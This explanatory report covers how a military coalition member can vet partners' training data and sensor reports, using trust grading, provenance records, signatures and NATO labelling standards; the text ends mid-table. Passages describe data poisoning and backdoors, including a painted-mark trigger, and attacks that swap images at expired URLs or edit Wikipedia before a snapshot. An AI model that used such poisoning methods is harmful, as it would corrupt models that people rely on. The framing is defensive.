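# Checking data from coalition partners before it is used to train models or fuse sensor reports

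## What coalition partners share and why it is checked

A military coalition is a group of armed forces, usually from several countries, that work towards a common objective while each keeps its own laws and security rules. Some coalitions are standing alliances, while others exist for a single operation and may gain or lose members during it. Members exchange camera images, sound recordings, radar reports, analysts' labels for this data and, increasingly, the artificial intelligence (AI) models they build from it. The *receiver* is the member deciding whether to use another member's data. *Vetting* is every check the receiver makes on that data before it can affect a model or a shared surveillance picture.

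The simplest reason for coalition partners to pool data is that they operate in different places. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019), in *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment*, give the example of a peacekeeping operation in which American and British forces hold neighbouring regions. Each force collects images of different terrain and different people, so a model trained on both collections could be much better than one trained on a single collection.

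Sensors also differ. *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Fusion for Coalition Operations* (Pham, Cirincione and colleagues, 2008) contrasts cheap, low-power devices that pick up sound, ground vibration or heat and can watch a wide area continuously with expensive cameras that give detail but draw more power. A system that combines several kinds of sensor can detect more and raise fewer false alarms. Some training examples are also scarce. Foreign governments and companies have asked Ukraine for its combat recordings because models need such material to learn how people and machines look and behave on a battlefield, according to *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times in March 2026.

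### Training and sensor fusion

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. In *training*, software repeatedly gives the model an example, compares the model's answer with the right one (the *label*), and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) to bring the two closer. Often a person has supplied the label, for instance by drawing a box round a vehicle and typing "truck". After training, the examples can stay in an archive while the model goes out to drones, aircraft and command posts, where it applies whatever it learned, good or bad, to every new input.

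One collection of training examples can affect analysis on a large scale. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian store of about 5 million battlefield images and video frames. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry, systems trained on it analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. If ambulances in one batch of images were labelled as supply trucks, these systems could repeat the mistake in any of those feeds.

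*Sensor fusion* combines individual reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is there. Each report, from a radar or a microphone for example, places something at a certain location at a certain moment. Software links successive reports of the same object into a *track*, a running estimate of that object's position and motion. If a British camera records dust on a road and an American microphone picks up a diesel engine in the same direction, the fused estimate can show a vehicle where each sensor alone gave only a hint. A false report can make a nonexistent vehicle appear in the estimate, or shift the track of a real object away from its true position.

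A false report usually does narrower harm than a bad training example, since later reports may correct the track, but the harm comes fast. Ukraine's DELTA system merges satellite images, radar and drone reconnaissance into one picture. Zuber and Herr (2026) write in *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, that it cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from about 72 hours to about two minutes. A partner that receives training images can spend weeks vetting them and questioning the sender, but one that receives a sensor report may have seconds, so much of its vetting has to rest on what it already knows about the source.

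### The US, the UK and Kish

A joint American and British research programme, the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), addressed this problem directly. It ran from 2016 to 2021 and brought together the US Army Research Laboratory, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and universities and companies in a consortium led by IBM. DAIS ITA had about 70 academic and research staff and about 36 doctoral students, according to its *Final Report* (2021). They did basic research and mostly produced papers, open-source code and early demonstrators, although several results had begun to move into later-stage military and civil development.

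The programme's central paper on learning from partners is Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*. They divide the life of an AI system into a cycle of three phases:

- **Learn:** people and software collect and clean training data, build a model from it and check the model's accuracy.
- **Infer:** the model turns new inputs into outputs, such as "truck, heading north".
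- **Act:** a person or another machine uses the output to decide or do something, and the results can go back into training.

Partners can cooperate in any phase. They can build a model together, exchange conclusions from their separate models, or coordinate how they act on those conclusions. Sharing training data belongs to the learn phase, and a fused surveillance picture belongs mostly to the infer phase. Because the phases form a cycle, errors in either can spread to the other. For example, a false track that nobody catches today may become a labelled example in next month's training set.

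For the learn phase, Verma and colleagues use a scenario in which three partners, the US, the UK and the invented country of Kish, want a common model. In this example, the model recognises military vehicles, one of the tasks Barclay and colleagues suggest for the same partners. Neither paper ranks the three by trust, but suppose that the US and the UK have worked together for decades, while Kish is a recent partner whose sensors, analysts and computer security they know only from outside. They would then have *partial trust* in Kish, as is usual in a coalition. They would rely on it for some data and some tasks but not for others, without proof that its data is sound or unsound.

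The partners can build their model in two ways. In *data sharing mode*, each sends its training data to a partner with enough computing power, here the US, which trains one model on all of it. In *model sharing mode*, each partner keeps its data, trains its own model on it, and sends the model to a server, again in the US, which merges the three models. Verma and colleagues call both modes "federated learning", although the term usually means only model sharing.

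Partners share models because they often cannot send raw data. A slow satellite link may not carry it. A very sharp image can reveal how good the camera is, and a series of images can reveal where it stands. Sharing a model instead makes the underlying data harder for the receiver to check. American analysts can look at Kish's images in data sharing mode, but in model sharing mode they get a long list of weights, and no one can tell by reading it whether the training images labeled as trucks showed trucks.

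Merging models can fail even when every partner is honest. The usual method repeatedly averages the weights of models that share the same internal design. Verma and colleagues give the example of three sites that measure the voltage and current of an electronic component under different conditions. Each site learns a different curve that captures only part of the true relationship, and a naive merger of the three fits that relationship badly. They offer two remedies. The sites can exchange a small number of samples, so that each model is trained on some data from the others' conditions. Or the system can record the range of conditions that each site's data covered and use each model only within that range. For three partners whose ranges partly overlap, the second remedy produces five models (the three originals, a merger of two of them and a merger of all three) and a selector that picks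 one according to the input. It works only where the ranges have clear boundaries, which are easier to define for a few measured quantities than for raw images. The first remedy works more widely, but the partners must be allowed to release at least some data.

The component example also applies to vetting. If Kish patrols mountains and the US patrols a coastal plain, Kish's data should look unfamiliar to the Americans, and much of its value comes from that difference. A check that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar would discard the data that makes the partner useful.

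### Why the receiver checks

Most faults in partners' data can arise without malice. One partner stores surveillance video at low resolution and another at high resolution. One writes "lorry" where another writes "truck", or, worse, both write "armoured vehicle" and mean different things by it. A partner may have no examples of some type of vehicle, or thousands of one type and a handful of the rest. Verma and colleagues argue that more examples should make a model more accurate but wrong ones make it less accurate, and that a partner gains from the exchange as long as it receives new examples that are free of noise. They propose an automated filter, a "data curator", that decides which offers to accept.

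Other faults are deliberate. *Data poisoning* is the alteration or insertion of training data to change what a model learns. One possible result is a *backdoor*, a learned fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. For example, a vehicle recogniser might work perfectly except that it labels a tank as a tractor when the tank carries a certain painted mark. Such a model could pass an accuracy test because ordinary test images do not contain the mark. DAIS ITA lists work on poisoned model updates among the programme's key achievements and describes the purpose of that work as defending against attacks by partners.

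A partner can pass on poisoned data even if its government is loyal and sincere. An enemy may have broken into Kish's archive or parked decoys in front of its cameras. Kish may also have mixed in commercial and open-source data, which Zuber and Herr warn is open to manipulation. Trusting Kish is therefore not enough reason for the receiver to trust its data.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell why a partner's data is poor. Pham and colleagues describe an operation in which American and British troops support a local government against an insurgency. British forces may be legally unable to give local forces a precise target location unless the identification meets British rules of engagement. American forces may be free to show the full capability of a long-range camera to the British but not to the local troops. A partner can therefore have good and lawful reasons to send a vague position or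 a degraded image, but to the receiver this may look much like carelessness or an attempt to mislead.

### How far sharing had gone by 2026

Sharing within NATO has remained patchy. The alliance has no central intelligence agency. Its 32 members each run their own intelligence cycle and decide what to share, when and with whom. Zuber and Herr argue that NATO has plenty of capable sensors but struggles with speed, integration and trust, because members keep surveillance data in separate national systems and release it selectively. NATO's Intelligence Fusion Centre has improved coordination, but national restrictions and uneven trust still limit it. A later NATO scheme promotes a "responsibility to share", but it remains voluntary.

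The brief proposes shared cloud computing in which each ally keeps ownership of its data while common infrastructure processes the data and controls how it is passed on. This could make sharing much faster but would help less with vetting. France, Germany and the US each have their own security certificate for cloud services, and the brief favors common criteria, but such a certificate covers the computers that hold an image, not whether the image is labeled correctly.

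A much smaller group, made up of Australia, the UK and the US, has gone further. Under the technology part of their security partnership, AUKUS, they have tried nearly every form of sharing described above, starting with models. At a British airfield in April 2023, they exchanged AI models between their uncrewed aircraft and retrained models in flight (Australian Department of Defence, 2023). Later that year, according to the UK Government, British algorithms processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) describes an August 2025 flight in which jointly developed AI ran live on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft. The project behind that AI builds models that classify undersea data, and its teams had tested new versions against each other in an American naval exercise in March 2025.

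After sharing models, the partners began to share data. Kimberly Sablon, a US defence official responsible for trusted AI, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems on American operational data alone. The partners have also built an algorithm that lets each of them process signals from the others' sonobuoys, the floating listening devices that aircraft drop to hunt submarines. Breaking Defense (2024) explains that sharing these signals is a concession even among such close allies, because the signals show what a country can hear, where it has put its buoys and which submarines it is following.

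By 2026 the partners had combined both uses of shared data in one experiment. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes three weeks in Britain during which intelligence from a British drone swarm went to a British server and then directly to American and Australian servers. The three armies also shared images for training AI. The account focuses on common machine languages and human control, and does not describe how each army checked the others' images. These were still trials, and *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, credits the partnership with important mechanisms for cooperation and experiment but argues that it has yet to show it can deliver.

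The largest known offer of training data came from outside both groups. Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April 2026, and in August it agreed to make Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform that holds its 5 million frames. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and that British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the underlying dataset. These protections are sensible, but they limit how the companies can check the data. The companies have to run any checks on the images inside the perimeter, with whatever tools Ukraine allows there, and the details Ukraine removes may include some that would have helped them compare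 an image with their own records.

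## What it means to trust a partner in part

Britain can rely on Ukraine's images to show real fighting without assuming that every vehicle in them is labelled correctly. *A Proposal for Trust Management in Coalition Environments* (Agrawal, Chivers and colleagues, 2008), an IBM report with American and British defence funding, defines trust as the expectation that someone will behave in a specific way in a given context. The Americans may expect Kish to report a ship's position correctly and still doubt that its analysts can tell a rocket launcher from a crane truck. Their partial trust in Kish is a mix of high and low expectations.

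Four components of trust matter when the receiver checks data. *Competence* means the partner's sensors, analysts and software produce correct data when nobody interferes. *Honesty* means the partner passes on what it has without inventing or altering anything, and admits when it is leaving something out. *Security against intruders* means what arrives is what the partner actually made. *Shared interests* mean the partner gains when the receiver has an accurate picture. Agrawal and colleagues take a slightly different list from earlier research: benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability. They add security later, at the planning stage, when members estimate how likely it is that attackers are hiding among a partner's users.

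An image from Kish is sound only if Kish is competent, honest and secure, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another. Shared interests affect which images Kish chooses to send and how long its honesty is likely to last, but they do not make an image right or wrong.

The basis of trust also changes over time. According to research that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, people first rely on a partner's reputation and role and on what third parties say. Once they have some shared history, they judge the partner's qualities directly, and after a long history they trust out of habit and stop evaluating. Kish is at the start of this process and Britain is near the end, so the Americans may look least closely at British data. Although decades of cooperation are good evidence of British honesty, they are weak evidence about whether someone has recently broken into a British server.

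### Five ways a partner's data can go wrong

Suppose Kish runs a coastal radar whose bearings are all three degrees too large. At a range of 20 kilometres, this puts a ship about one kilometre from its true position. The operators are honest but don't know about the error. The Americans can find it by comparing Kish's reports with the known position of one of their own ships, then subtract three degrees from each bearing. They have to trust their own position record and assume that the error stays constant between checks. If it does, the corrected radar may be as useful as any other, and discarding its reports would be wasteful.

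Two forces' labels can differ because their conventions differ, even when the sensor and the analysts are sound. Kish may use "armoured vehicle" for anything with armour plate, including ambulances, while the Americans use it only for vehicles that carry weapons. To check for this, both forces can label the same few hundred images and count which Kish labels correspond to each American one. A difference in convention concentrates the disagreements in a few pairs of labels, whereas careless labelling tends to scatter them. If Kish's categories are finer than the American ones, a translation rule fixes the problem. If they are coarser, someone has to go back to the images, because no rule can separate the ambulances from the armed vehicles.

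Honest organisations can produce badly wrong totals when their records do not fit together. Phillips, Ting and Demurjian (2002), in *Information Sharing and Security in Dynamic Coalitions*, cite the death count after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which fell from 6,000 to 3,040 in three months, mostly because of duplicate reports and confusion in the early figures.

If an intruder has penetrated Kish's network, asking Kish's officers about the data is not much use. They will vouch for it in good faith, and their record will look good because it dates from before the break-in. The Americans need to check machines and files instead, for instance by comparing the images they received with copies that stayed at the camera, out of the intruder's reach. Digital signatures can expose changes made after signing, but not false data from an intruder who holds the signing key.

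Political shading is harder to find, since every item Kish sends may be true. Suppose smugglers bring weapons across two borders, and Kish sends images from only one of them because it needs the goodwill of the neighbour on the other. An analyst who checks the images one by one will pass them all. To notice the gap, the analyst has to know where Kish's cameras stood, when they ran and roughly how many images they usually produce. The images would still be useful for training a model to recognise smugglers' trucks, but not for estimating which border most trucks cross.

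Coalition partners also normally withhold some data. Phillips and colleagues recommend that American systems show a foreign partner only the part of the military map that covers the crisis area. Unless the Americans mark where the shared area ends, the partner cannot tell empty ground from ground the Americans have blanked out. An honest sender can mark what it has left out without revealing the contents.

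A deceptive partner adapts to the checks. If Kish knows which ship the Americans use as a reference, it can report that ship correctly and falsify the positions of the others. If it knows that the Americans judge partners by past performance, it can send accurate reports of little importance for a year and then lie once about something important. Labelling images together works well with an honest partner, but it shows a deceptive one what checks its data must pass. The Americans therefore need evidence that Kish can neither influence nor predict, such as data from a sensor under someone else's control or reference images that they have never shown to anyone.

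At first the receiver sees only the error, and the same error can have several causes. A loose mounting, an intruder or an order from the capital could each shift a radar bearing by three degrees. Checking which ships are affected helps a little to identify the cause, because a loose mounting shifts fishing boats and warships alike, while a deliberate error is more likely to affect only the warships. However, a careful deceiver would shift both to make the error look accidental. The Americans can also tell Kish about the error and see whether it goes away, but this warns a dishonest partner as well as helping an honest one. If they can measure the error on every ship, they can correct current reports without knowing the cause, though the cause still affects what errors they should expect later.

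### Grading the source and grading the report

Trust in a source is a judgement about its reports in general, separate from belief in any one report. Military intelligence has long graded the two separately, on a pair of six-point scales that *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) calls the Admiralty System or NATO System. The definitions below paraphrase a 2003 NATO standard, which Valentina Dragos reproduced in a post to a working group.

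| Source | Meaning | Report | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: past success, but some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but the source may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use and some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
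| D | Not usually reliable: more often unreliable than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| F | Unknown: no past use | 6 | Unknown: nothing to compare it with |

Officers must judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's credibility (the number) independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2, and a report from the same source that nobody can check against other information gets B6. Separate grades stop an unlikely report from being accepted just because its source has a good reputation. They also let a receiver use a confirmed report from an unreliable source.

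The scales have two weaknesses for coalition data. Grades 3 to 5 largely measure how well a report fits what the receiver already believes, so a true report of something new starts with a low credibility rating, even though partners are often there to supply new information. The letters record how often a source fails but not why. A radar with a constant error and a habitual liar could both get a D, although subtracting the error would correct the radar's reports. One proposed alternative classifies sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and content as true, indeterminate or false. This separates the radar from the liar but has no category for an honest partner with an intruder in its network.

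### Do analysts keep the grades apart?

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two grades, either reliability or "accuracy" (the Army's name for the second scale at the time), and estimated how likely each possible value of the missing grade was. They did this task twice, two weeks apart. Ten captains treated all six values as equally likely, whatever the remaining grade. The other 27 expected the grades to match, A with 1, B with 2 and so on.

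Samet took this as evidence that most officers do not treat the scales as independent. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an officer can judge source and report separately and still reasonably expect good sources to send mostly true reports. The captains' own answers are stronger evidence, because 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

Samet also describes grades from an earlier Army field exercise that support the same conclusion. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of the grades officers gave, 87% were matching pairs and 74% were B2. A receiver learns little from such a common grade. B2 is also a comfortable grade to give, since it is favourable without sounding overconfident.

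The captains largely agreed on how to rank the grades but not on what each grade meant. They estimated the probability that a report was true for each of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5. The average rank correlation between two captains was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But when they gave a probability for each grade on its own, their estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. These officers served in one army and were taking the same course. Samet did not test officers from different armies, who might well disagree more. Until the US and Kish have agreed on probabilities for the grades, the Americans should not assume that a C from Kish means the same as their own.

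The captains also gave more weight to a report's accuracy grade than to its source's reliability grade. In another task, they had to decide which of two camps the enemy would attack. One warning came from the more reliable source, and the other had the better accuracy grade. They followed the accuracy grade in 72% of choices in the first session and 78% in the second. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source a probability of 0.75, about the same as a possibly true report from a completely reliable one (0.74).

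In later experiments, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023, *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*) found no sign that people weighted source reliability and information credibility unequally when judging whether information was accurate. The wording of the question seems to matter. When 74 Canadian and British analysts judged both A5 information (reliable source, improbable content) and E1 information (unreliable source, confirmed content), they rated E1 as more likely to be accurate but A5 as more trustworthy. If a form asks whether partner data is "trustworthy", people may therefore judge the partner instead of the data.

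Mandel and colleagues also found that people repeated their own judgements less consistently when the letter and number grades clashed, but this result depended on how they measured inconsistency. Their measure tended to give lower error to extreme answers, which are most common when the grades match. Under a different measure, the same data had the lowest error for moderately mismatched grades, so it is still unclear whether clashing grades make judgements less consistent.

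### When a partner forwards someone else's data

Suppose Kish forwards images from a border militia that no other member has worked with. The Americans know how good Kish's own cameras are, but they can't infer from that how well Kish judges militias. They can rely on Kish's word about the images only if they also have reason to trust its judgement of other people's data. Even then, the images need separate source grades for Kish and the militia, so that images from a militia Kish would rate E don't reach the Americans under Kish's own B.

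Chains become misleading when they share a link. Agrawal and colleagues describe two operations that trust systems commonly use. *Discounting*, written ⊗, weakens an opinion according to how much one trusts the person giving it. *Consensus*, written ⊕, merges two opinions on the same subject. Imagine that Australia asks the US and the UK about the militia, and both answer from what Kish has told them. Let *a* be Australia's trust in each ally's judgement, *b* each ally's trust in Kish's judgement, and *c* Kish's opinion of the militia. If each ally works out its own answer and Australia merges them, the result is:

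(*a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c*) ⊕ (*a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c*)

This counts Kish's opinion twice, although the consensus operation assumes that the opinions are independent. A more accurate calculation first merges what the allies think of Kish and then uses Kish's opinion once:

((*a* ⊗ *b*) ⊕ (*a* ⊗ *b*)) ⊗ *c*

For example, let *a* and *b* be 0.9 and *c* be 0.5. Let discounting be multiplication and consensus be the chance that at least one of two independent opinions is right. The first formula gives about 0.65 and the second about 0.48. The first makes Australia more confident in the militia than Kish is, although Kish is the only member that has dealt with it.

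The second formula requires knowing who heard what from whom, which members may want to keep secret. The grading scheme is little help with this. *Quantitative Information Evaluation*, a book chapter on modelling such grades, criticises military doctrine for giving too little consideration to relations between sources that report the same information. The NATO standard reserves grade 1 for information that certainly comes from a different source, but a letter and a number cannot record that the American and British reports both came from Kish.

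In the IBM model that Agrawal and colleagues propose, members accept liability for one another instead of giving opinions. A member that vouches for another issues a signed certificate stating how much of a resource it will supply if the other fails. Each resource has its own figure, since five acoustic sensors cannot replace ten scouts. In their example, a chain of certificates for 10,000, 100 and 600 units guarantees 100 units, the smallest of the three amounts. A second chain, which shares no links (certificates) with the first, guarantees another 200, for a total of 300. For a larger network, the guaranteed total is the *maximum flow*, the most that can pass from one end to the other without exceeding the limit on any link.

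This prevents double counting, because the total guaranteed for the militia through Kish cannot exceed the amount on Kish's own certificate, however many allies recommend Kish. Each certificate also gives the issuer's estimate of the probability that the other member will deliver, and members can estimate this in different ways. But the receiver must completely trust the member at the start of the chain.

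The model is a design that has not been tested in the field, and it deals with partners that fail to supply something. If Kish's five sensors never arrive, everyone notices and another member can send five more. But false labels on Kish's images may go unnoticed, and a thousand replacement images will not by themselves undo what a model trained on the bad ones has learned. The principle that vouching should cost something is still useful. If Kish had to pay for relabelling the militia's images whenever they turned out to be bad, it would have a good reason to check them before forwarding them.

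### Partners who may become opponents

Phillips and colleagues define the *dynamic coalition problem* as the risks that arise when members of a quickly formed coalition have to share information and resources. Members are often partners in one crisis and adversaries in another. They illustrate this with five nearly simultaneous crises in Europe, including an earthquake, a shipwreck and a military operation in Kosovo, each involving different countries or organisations. One participant, Kish, could be helping the Americans after the earthquake while working against them elsewhere.

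Phillips and colleagues are mainly concerned with protecting the information a country gives away, but the data it has received from a partner can also do harm if that partner changes sides. A model trained on Kish's images may stay in service for years, and a fault that Kish planted while it was a partner would still be there after it became an opponent. The Americans also take a risk if they tell Kish how they caught a batch of mislabelled trucks. Kish's next batch may be better, but Kish would also know what the check can detect, and could use that knowledge if it became an opponent.

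Some parts of trust hold up better than others when a partner changes sides. An army that could calibrate its radar in spring can probably still do so in autumn, but a year of honest reports under shared interests is weak evidence of honesty once those interests diverge. A time limit on trust is a sensible precaution. Phillips and colleagues want access to information to end when a user's part in a crisis ends, and the certificates in the IBM model can expire in the same way.

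### Should each country have one trust score?

A single score per country would have advantages. A fusion system with seconds to decide can use a number more easily than a file of past reports. If a partner has no history, its nationality may be almost the only basis the receiver has for judging its data. An order to withhold data, or an intruder in a central archive, can also affect everything a country sends.

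Samet suggested replacing the letter and number on each report with one probability that the report is true. The source's record would stay on file, and the source's latest reliability figure could serve as the estimate when nothing else was known about a report. But he thought it might be worth keeping separate reliability figures for different categories of information from the same source.

Separate accuracy figures for each type of data are more useful than a single average. If Kish's ship positions are right 95% of the time and its vehicle labels 65% of the time, its average across equal numbers of each is 80%, which understates the accuracy of the positions and overstates that of the labels. An average also hides the reason for the errors. A partner whose radar is wrong in one report out of five gets the same score as a partner that lies in one report out of five, although an engineer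 can fix only the first problem.

The whole coalition also cannot easily share one score for a partner, because trust depends partly on the member doing the trusting, including its general willingness to trust, its situation and its history with the partner. Agrawal and colleagues argue that online marketplaces can treat their honest users as broadly alike, while even well-meaning coalition members differ considerably. For example, Britain could be right to accept Kish's images for a model that counts trucks, even if the US is right to refuse them for a model that helps to choose targets.

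A national score is better used as a starting point for kinds of data that a partner has never sent before. Once the receiver has some evidence, it should grade Kish's ship positions and vehicle labels separately, so that it can set different acceptance rules for each. Each grade should include a date and a note of the likely cause of any errors. But if the receiver finds evidence of a break-in or a deliberate lie, it should lower all of Kish's grades until it knows how far the problem extends, because an intruder who has changed the vehicle labels may also have reached the ship positions.

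## Provenance and integrity

A separate grade for Kish's vehicle labels is useful only if the Americans can tell which images came from Kish and whether anyone altered them on the way. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. *Integrity* means the data has not changed since a known moment. A receiver checks both with hashes, digital signatures, certificates and labels bound to the data.

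### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short number computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file, however long, into a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Kish computes the hash before it sends an image, and the Americans compute it again on arrival. If the two hashes match, the image did not change in between.

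Comparing hashes catches both damage from a bad radio link and tampering in an archive. An intruder who can replace both the image and its hash can defeat the check, so the Americans must get the hash by a route the intruder cannot alter. A mismatch also doesn't show what caused it. The hashes will differ whether a relay station compressed the image to fit a slow link or someone painted out a tank.

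A *digital signature* ties the hash to whoever holds a particular key. Kish creates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everyone. Its software combines the private key with the image's hash to produce the signature. The Americans' software then uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the image. An intruder who alters the image cannot make a matching signature without the private key. The Americans have to trust that the public key belongs to Kish and that nobody has stolen the private one.

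*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued jointly with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends signature methods that can resist quantum computers. This is sensible because training data may stay in an archive for decades, and once someone can forge a signature, it no longer shows who signed the data.

### Certificates across national authorities

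A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, unit or device. A *certification authority* issues it, and each country's armed forces can run their own. The U.S. Treasury, which runs such an authority, explains that users of a certificate must judge how far to rely on it, and that the authority's published policy helps them do so. In *cross-certification*, one authority assesses another's policies and recognises those it finds acceptable. Once the American authority has recognised the Australian one's policies, an American computer can follow a chain of certificates from its own authority to the Australian one, and then to an Australian analyst's key.

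The US Department of Defense's *Category III* rules cover allied and coalition certificate authorities. Besides having compatible technology, a foreign authority must sign a cross-certification agreement and have a sponsor in the department who intends to rely on its certificates. The agreement follows a common framework for members of the Combined Communications-Electronics Board, a body of the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), but Kish is not a member. In a short operation, the Americans might instead issue certificates to Kish's units or collect Kish's public keys in person.

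The Australian defence authority gives certificates to regular and reserve troops, civil servants and members of the cadets. A valid certificate therefore shows that Australia recognises the holder as one of its people. This helps in judging security against intruders, but it is almost no evidence of the holder's honesty or competence, such as the ability to tell a rocket launcher from a crane truck.

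When someone steals a key, the authority also has to revoke its certificate and let receivers know. *TACTICS* (2015), a proposal for military radio networks, calls for revocation methods that work over weak links, so that a coalition can quickly remove equipment and users it suspects of compromise. Without an update, an outpost that lost contact on Monday will accept an image on Wednesday even if Kish revoked the signing key on Tuesday. The outpost can wait for the next update before using images for training, but it may have to act on a sensor report after checking it only against an old revocation list.

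### Labels bound to the data

So far "label" has meant the right answer attached to a training example, such as "truck". A *confidentiality label* instead shows how secret a file is and who may receive it. NATO has one standardisation agreement (STANAG) for writing these labels, STANAG 4774, and another for attaching them to data, STANAG 4778. A third, STANAG 5636, covers the descriptions that help people find a file.

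Isode, a company that sells military messaging software, has published a complete 4774 label from a multinational trial (Isode, 2026). The label lists the security policy that defines its terms (CWIX25), the classification (SECRET), the permitted recipient (Australia), the creation date (18 April 2025) and a review date nine years later. Before software opens the file for someone, it compares the label with that person's clearance under the same policy.

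A label is of little use if someone can move it to another file. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), the catalogue entry for STANAG 4778, lists as a primary goal binding metadata (information about data) to the data consistently throughout its life and across organisations. The standard covers bindings of different strengths. A strong binding uses a digital signature over both label and data, so a receiver can verify that the label is valid, that it belongs to this file and that the file has not changed since the label was attached. Different parts of one file can also carry different labels.

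The signature is optional, however. The 4778 file format does not require integrity protection, according to NATO's entry for it in the register of internet file types (IANA, 2023). The Americans therefore need their own rule to reject unsigned bindings. The file may also contain a link to the image instead of the image itself. Unless a signed hash fixes the image's contents, whoever controls the linked server can replace the image.

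Partners often use different security policies, and Isode describes servers that translate labels from one policy to another as messages cross between national networks. Translation changes the label, so Kish's signature no longer matches and the server has to sign the new version. The Americans then have to trust that server, unless it also forwards Kish's original signed package.

These standards mainly protect secrets. The Open Geospatial Consortium's *Data Centric Security Engineering Report* (2021), which describes a trial of NATO labels on map data, justifies the approach by the risk that an outsider could intercept the data. But STANAG 4778 can also bind other metadata. A coalition could use it to attach the camera's identity, the processing history and the label an analyst assigned, such as "truck". This metadata would be much more useful for vetting than a classification such as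 "SECRET".

The Five Eyes allies developed a parallel standard, ACP 240, and Virtru (2025), a data-security company, reported that they had adopted it. Isode writes that the board responsible for ACP 240 has since decided to align the standard's core labelling and access rules with NATO's. Both companies sell products for these standards and have an interest in presenting them as established, but a common format would at least reduce the translation problem.

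### What the 2025 guidance recommends

The agencies behind the May 2025 guidance include the NSA, its three foreign counterparts, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They wrote it for a broad audience, including defence contractors and owners of national security systems. Coalition data fits well into what they call the *data supply chain*, the path from whoever collects data to whoever trains a model on it.

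Receivers should check a dataset before storing it and sign it on arrival. Anyone who changes an item should sign the new version. A lasting change, such as a crop or resize, should be saved as a separate database entry so that the original stays in place. The NSA guidance recommends keeping these records in an *append-only ledger*, which accepts new entries but no edits to old ones. One way to build it is to include in each entry the hash of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. A partner that alone holds the ledger can still rebuild the whole chain after changing an entry, but another partner that kept a copy of yesterday's last hash can detect the rewrite.

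Before each training run, the receiver should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the database. The guidance also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their systems are free of *known* compromised data. This is weak assurance from a partner like Kish, which may not have noticed an intruder in its archive.

The guidance describes two attacks that matter to a receiver whose partner mixes in open-source data. The first exploits the fact that some public image collections are only lists of web addresses. When the registration of an address expires, an attacker can buy it and put different images there. For one such collection, as little as $60 could buy enough addresses for an effective attack. The receiver can detect the swap by checking each image against a hash recorded when the list was made. The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes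 snapshots of its pages at predictable times. An attacker can insert false text just before a snapshot, and one analysis estimated that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. A hash of the snapshot can't reveal this attack, because the false text is already there when the hash is computed.

The agencies counter maliciously modified data with provenance records, searches for statistical anomalies, and cleaning before every training run. They also treat missing metadata as a risk in itself, because a receiver who does not know how data was collected may misread it. They recommend checking that metadata is complete and consistent, and filling gaps from reference data or trusted third parties.

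*Data drift* is a change over time in the inputs to a working model, for instance when snow covers the roads and the model was trained only on summer images. The guidance's rule of thumb is that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for a verdict because drift can be abrupt, as in the guidance's own example of a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, and a patient attacker can make changes slowly. Provenance records can help more. If they show that Kish installed a new camera on the day its images changed, the Americans have an innocent explanation to test.

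There has been at least some progress since. In April, TMCnet (2026) carried a Virtru press release welcoming NSA guidance that refers to two formats for packaging data with its access rules. One of them is the format at the core of ACP 240. Such formats can control who opens Kish's images, but they do not verify that an image's label is correct.

### One drone image from camera to training set

Suppose a Kish drone photographs a vehicle on a mountain road, every step follows good practice, and nobody has stolen any of the keys. The table shows the records the image collects.

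| Step | Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera signs the image, time and position | A device with this key produced these pixels and readings | Whether the readings are right and the scene is real |
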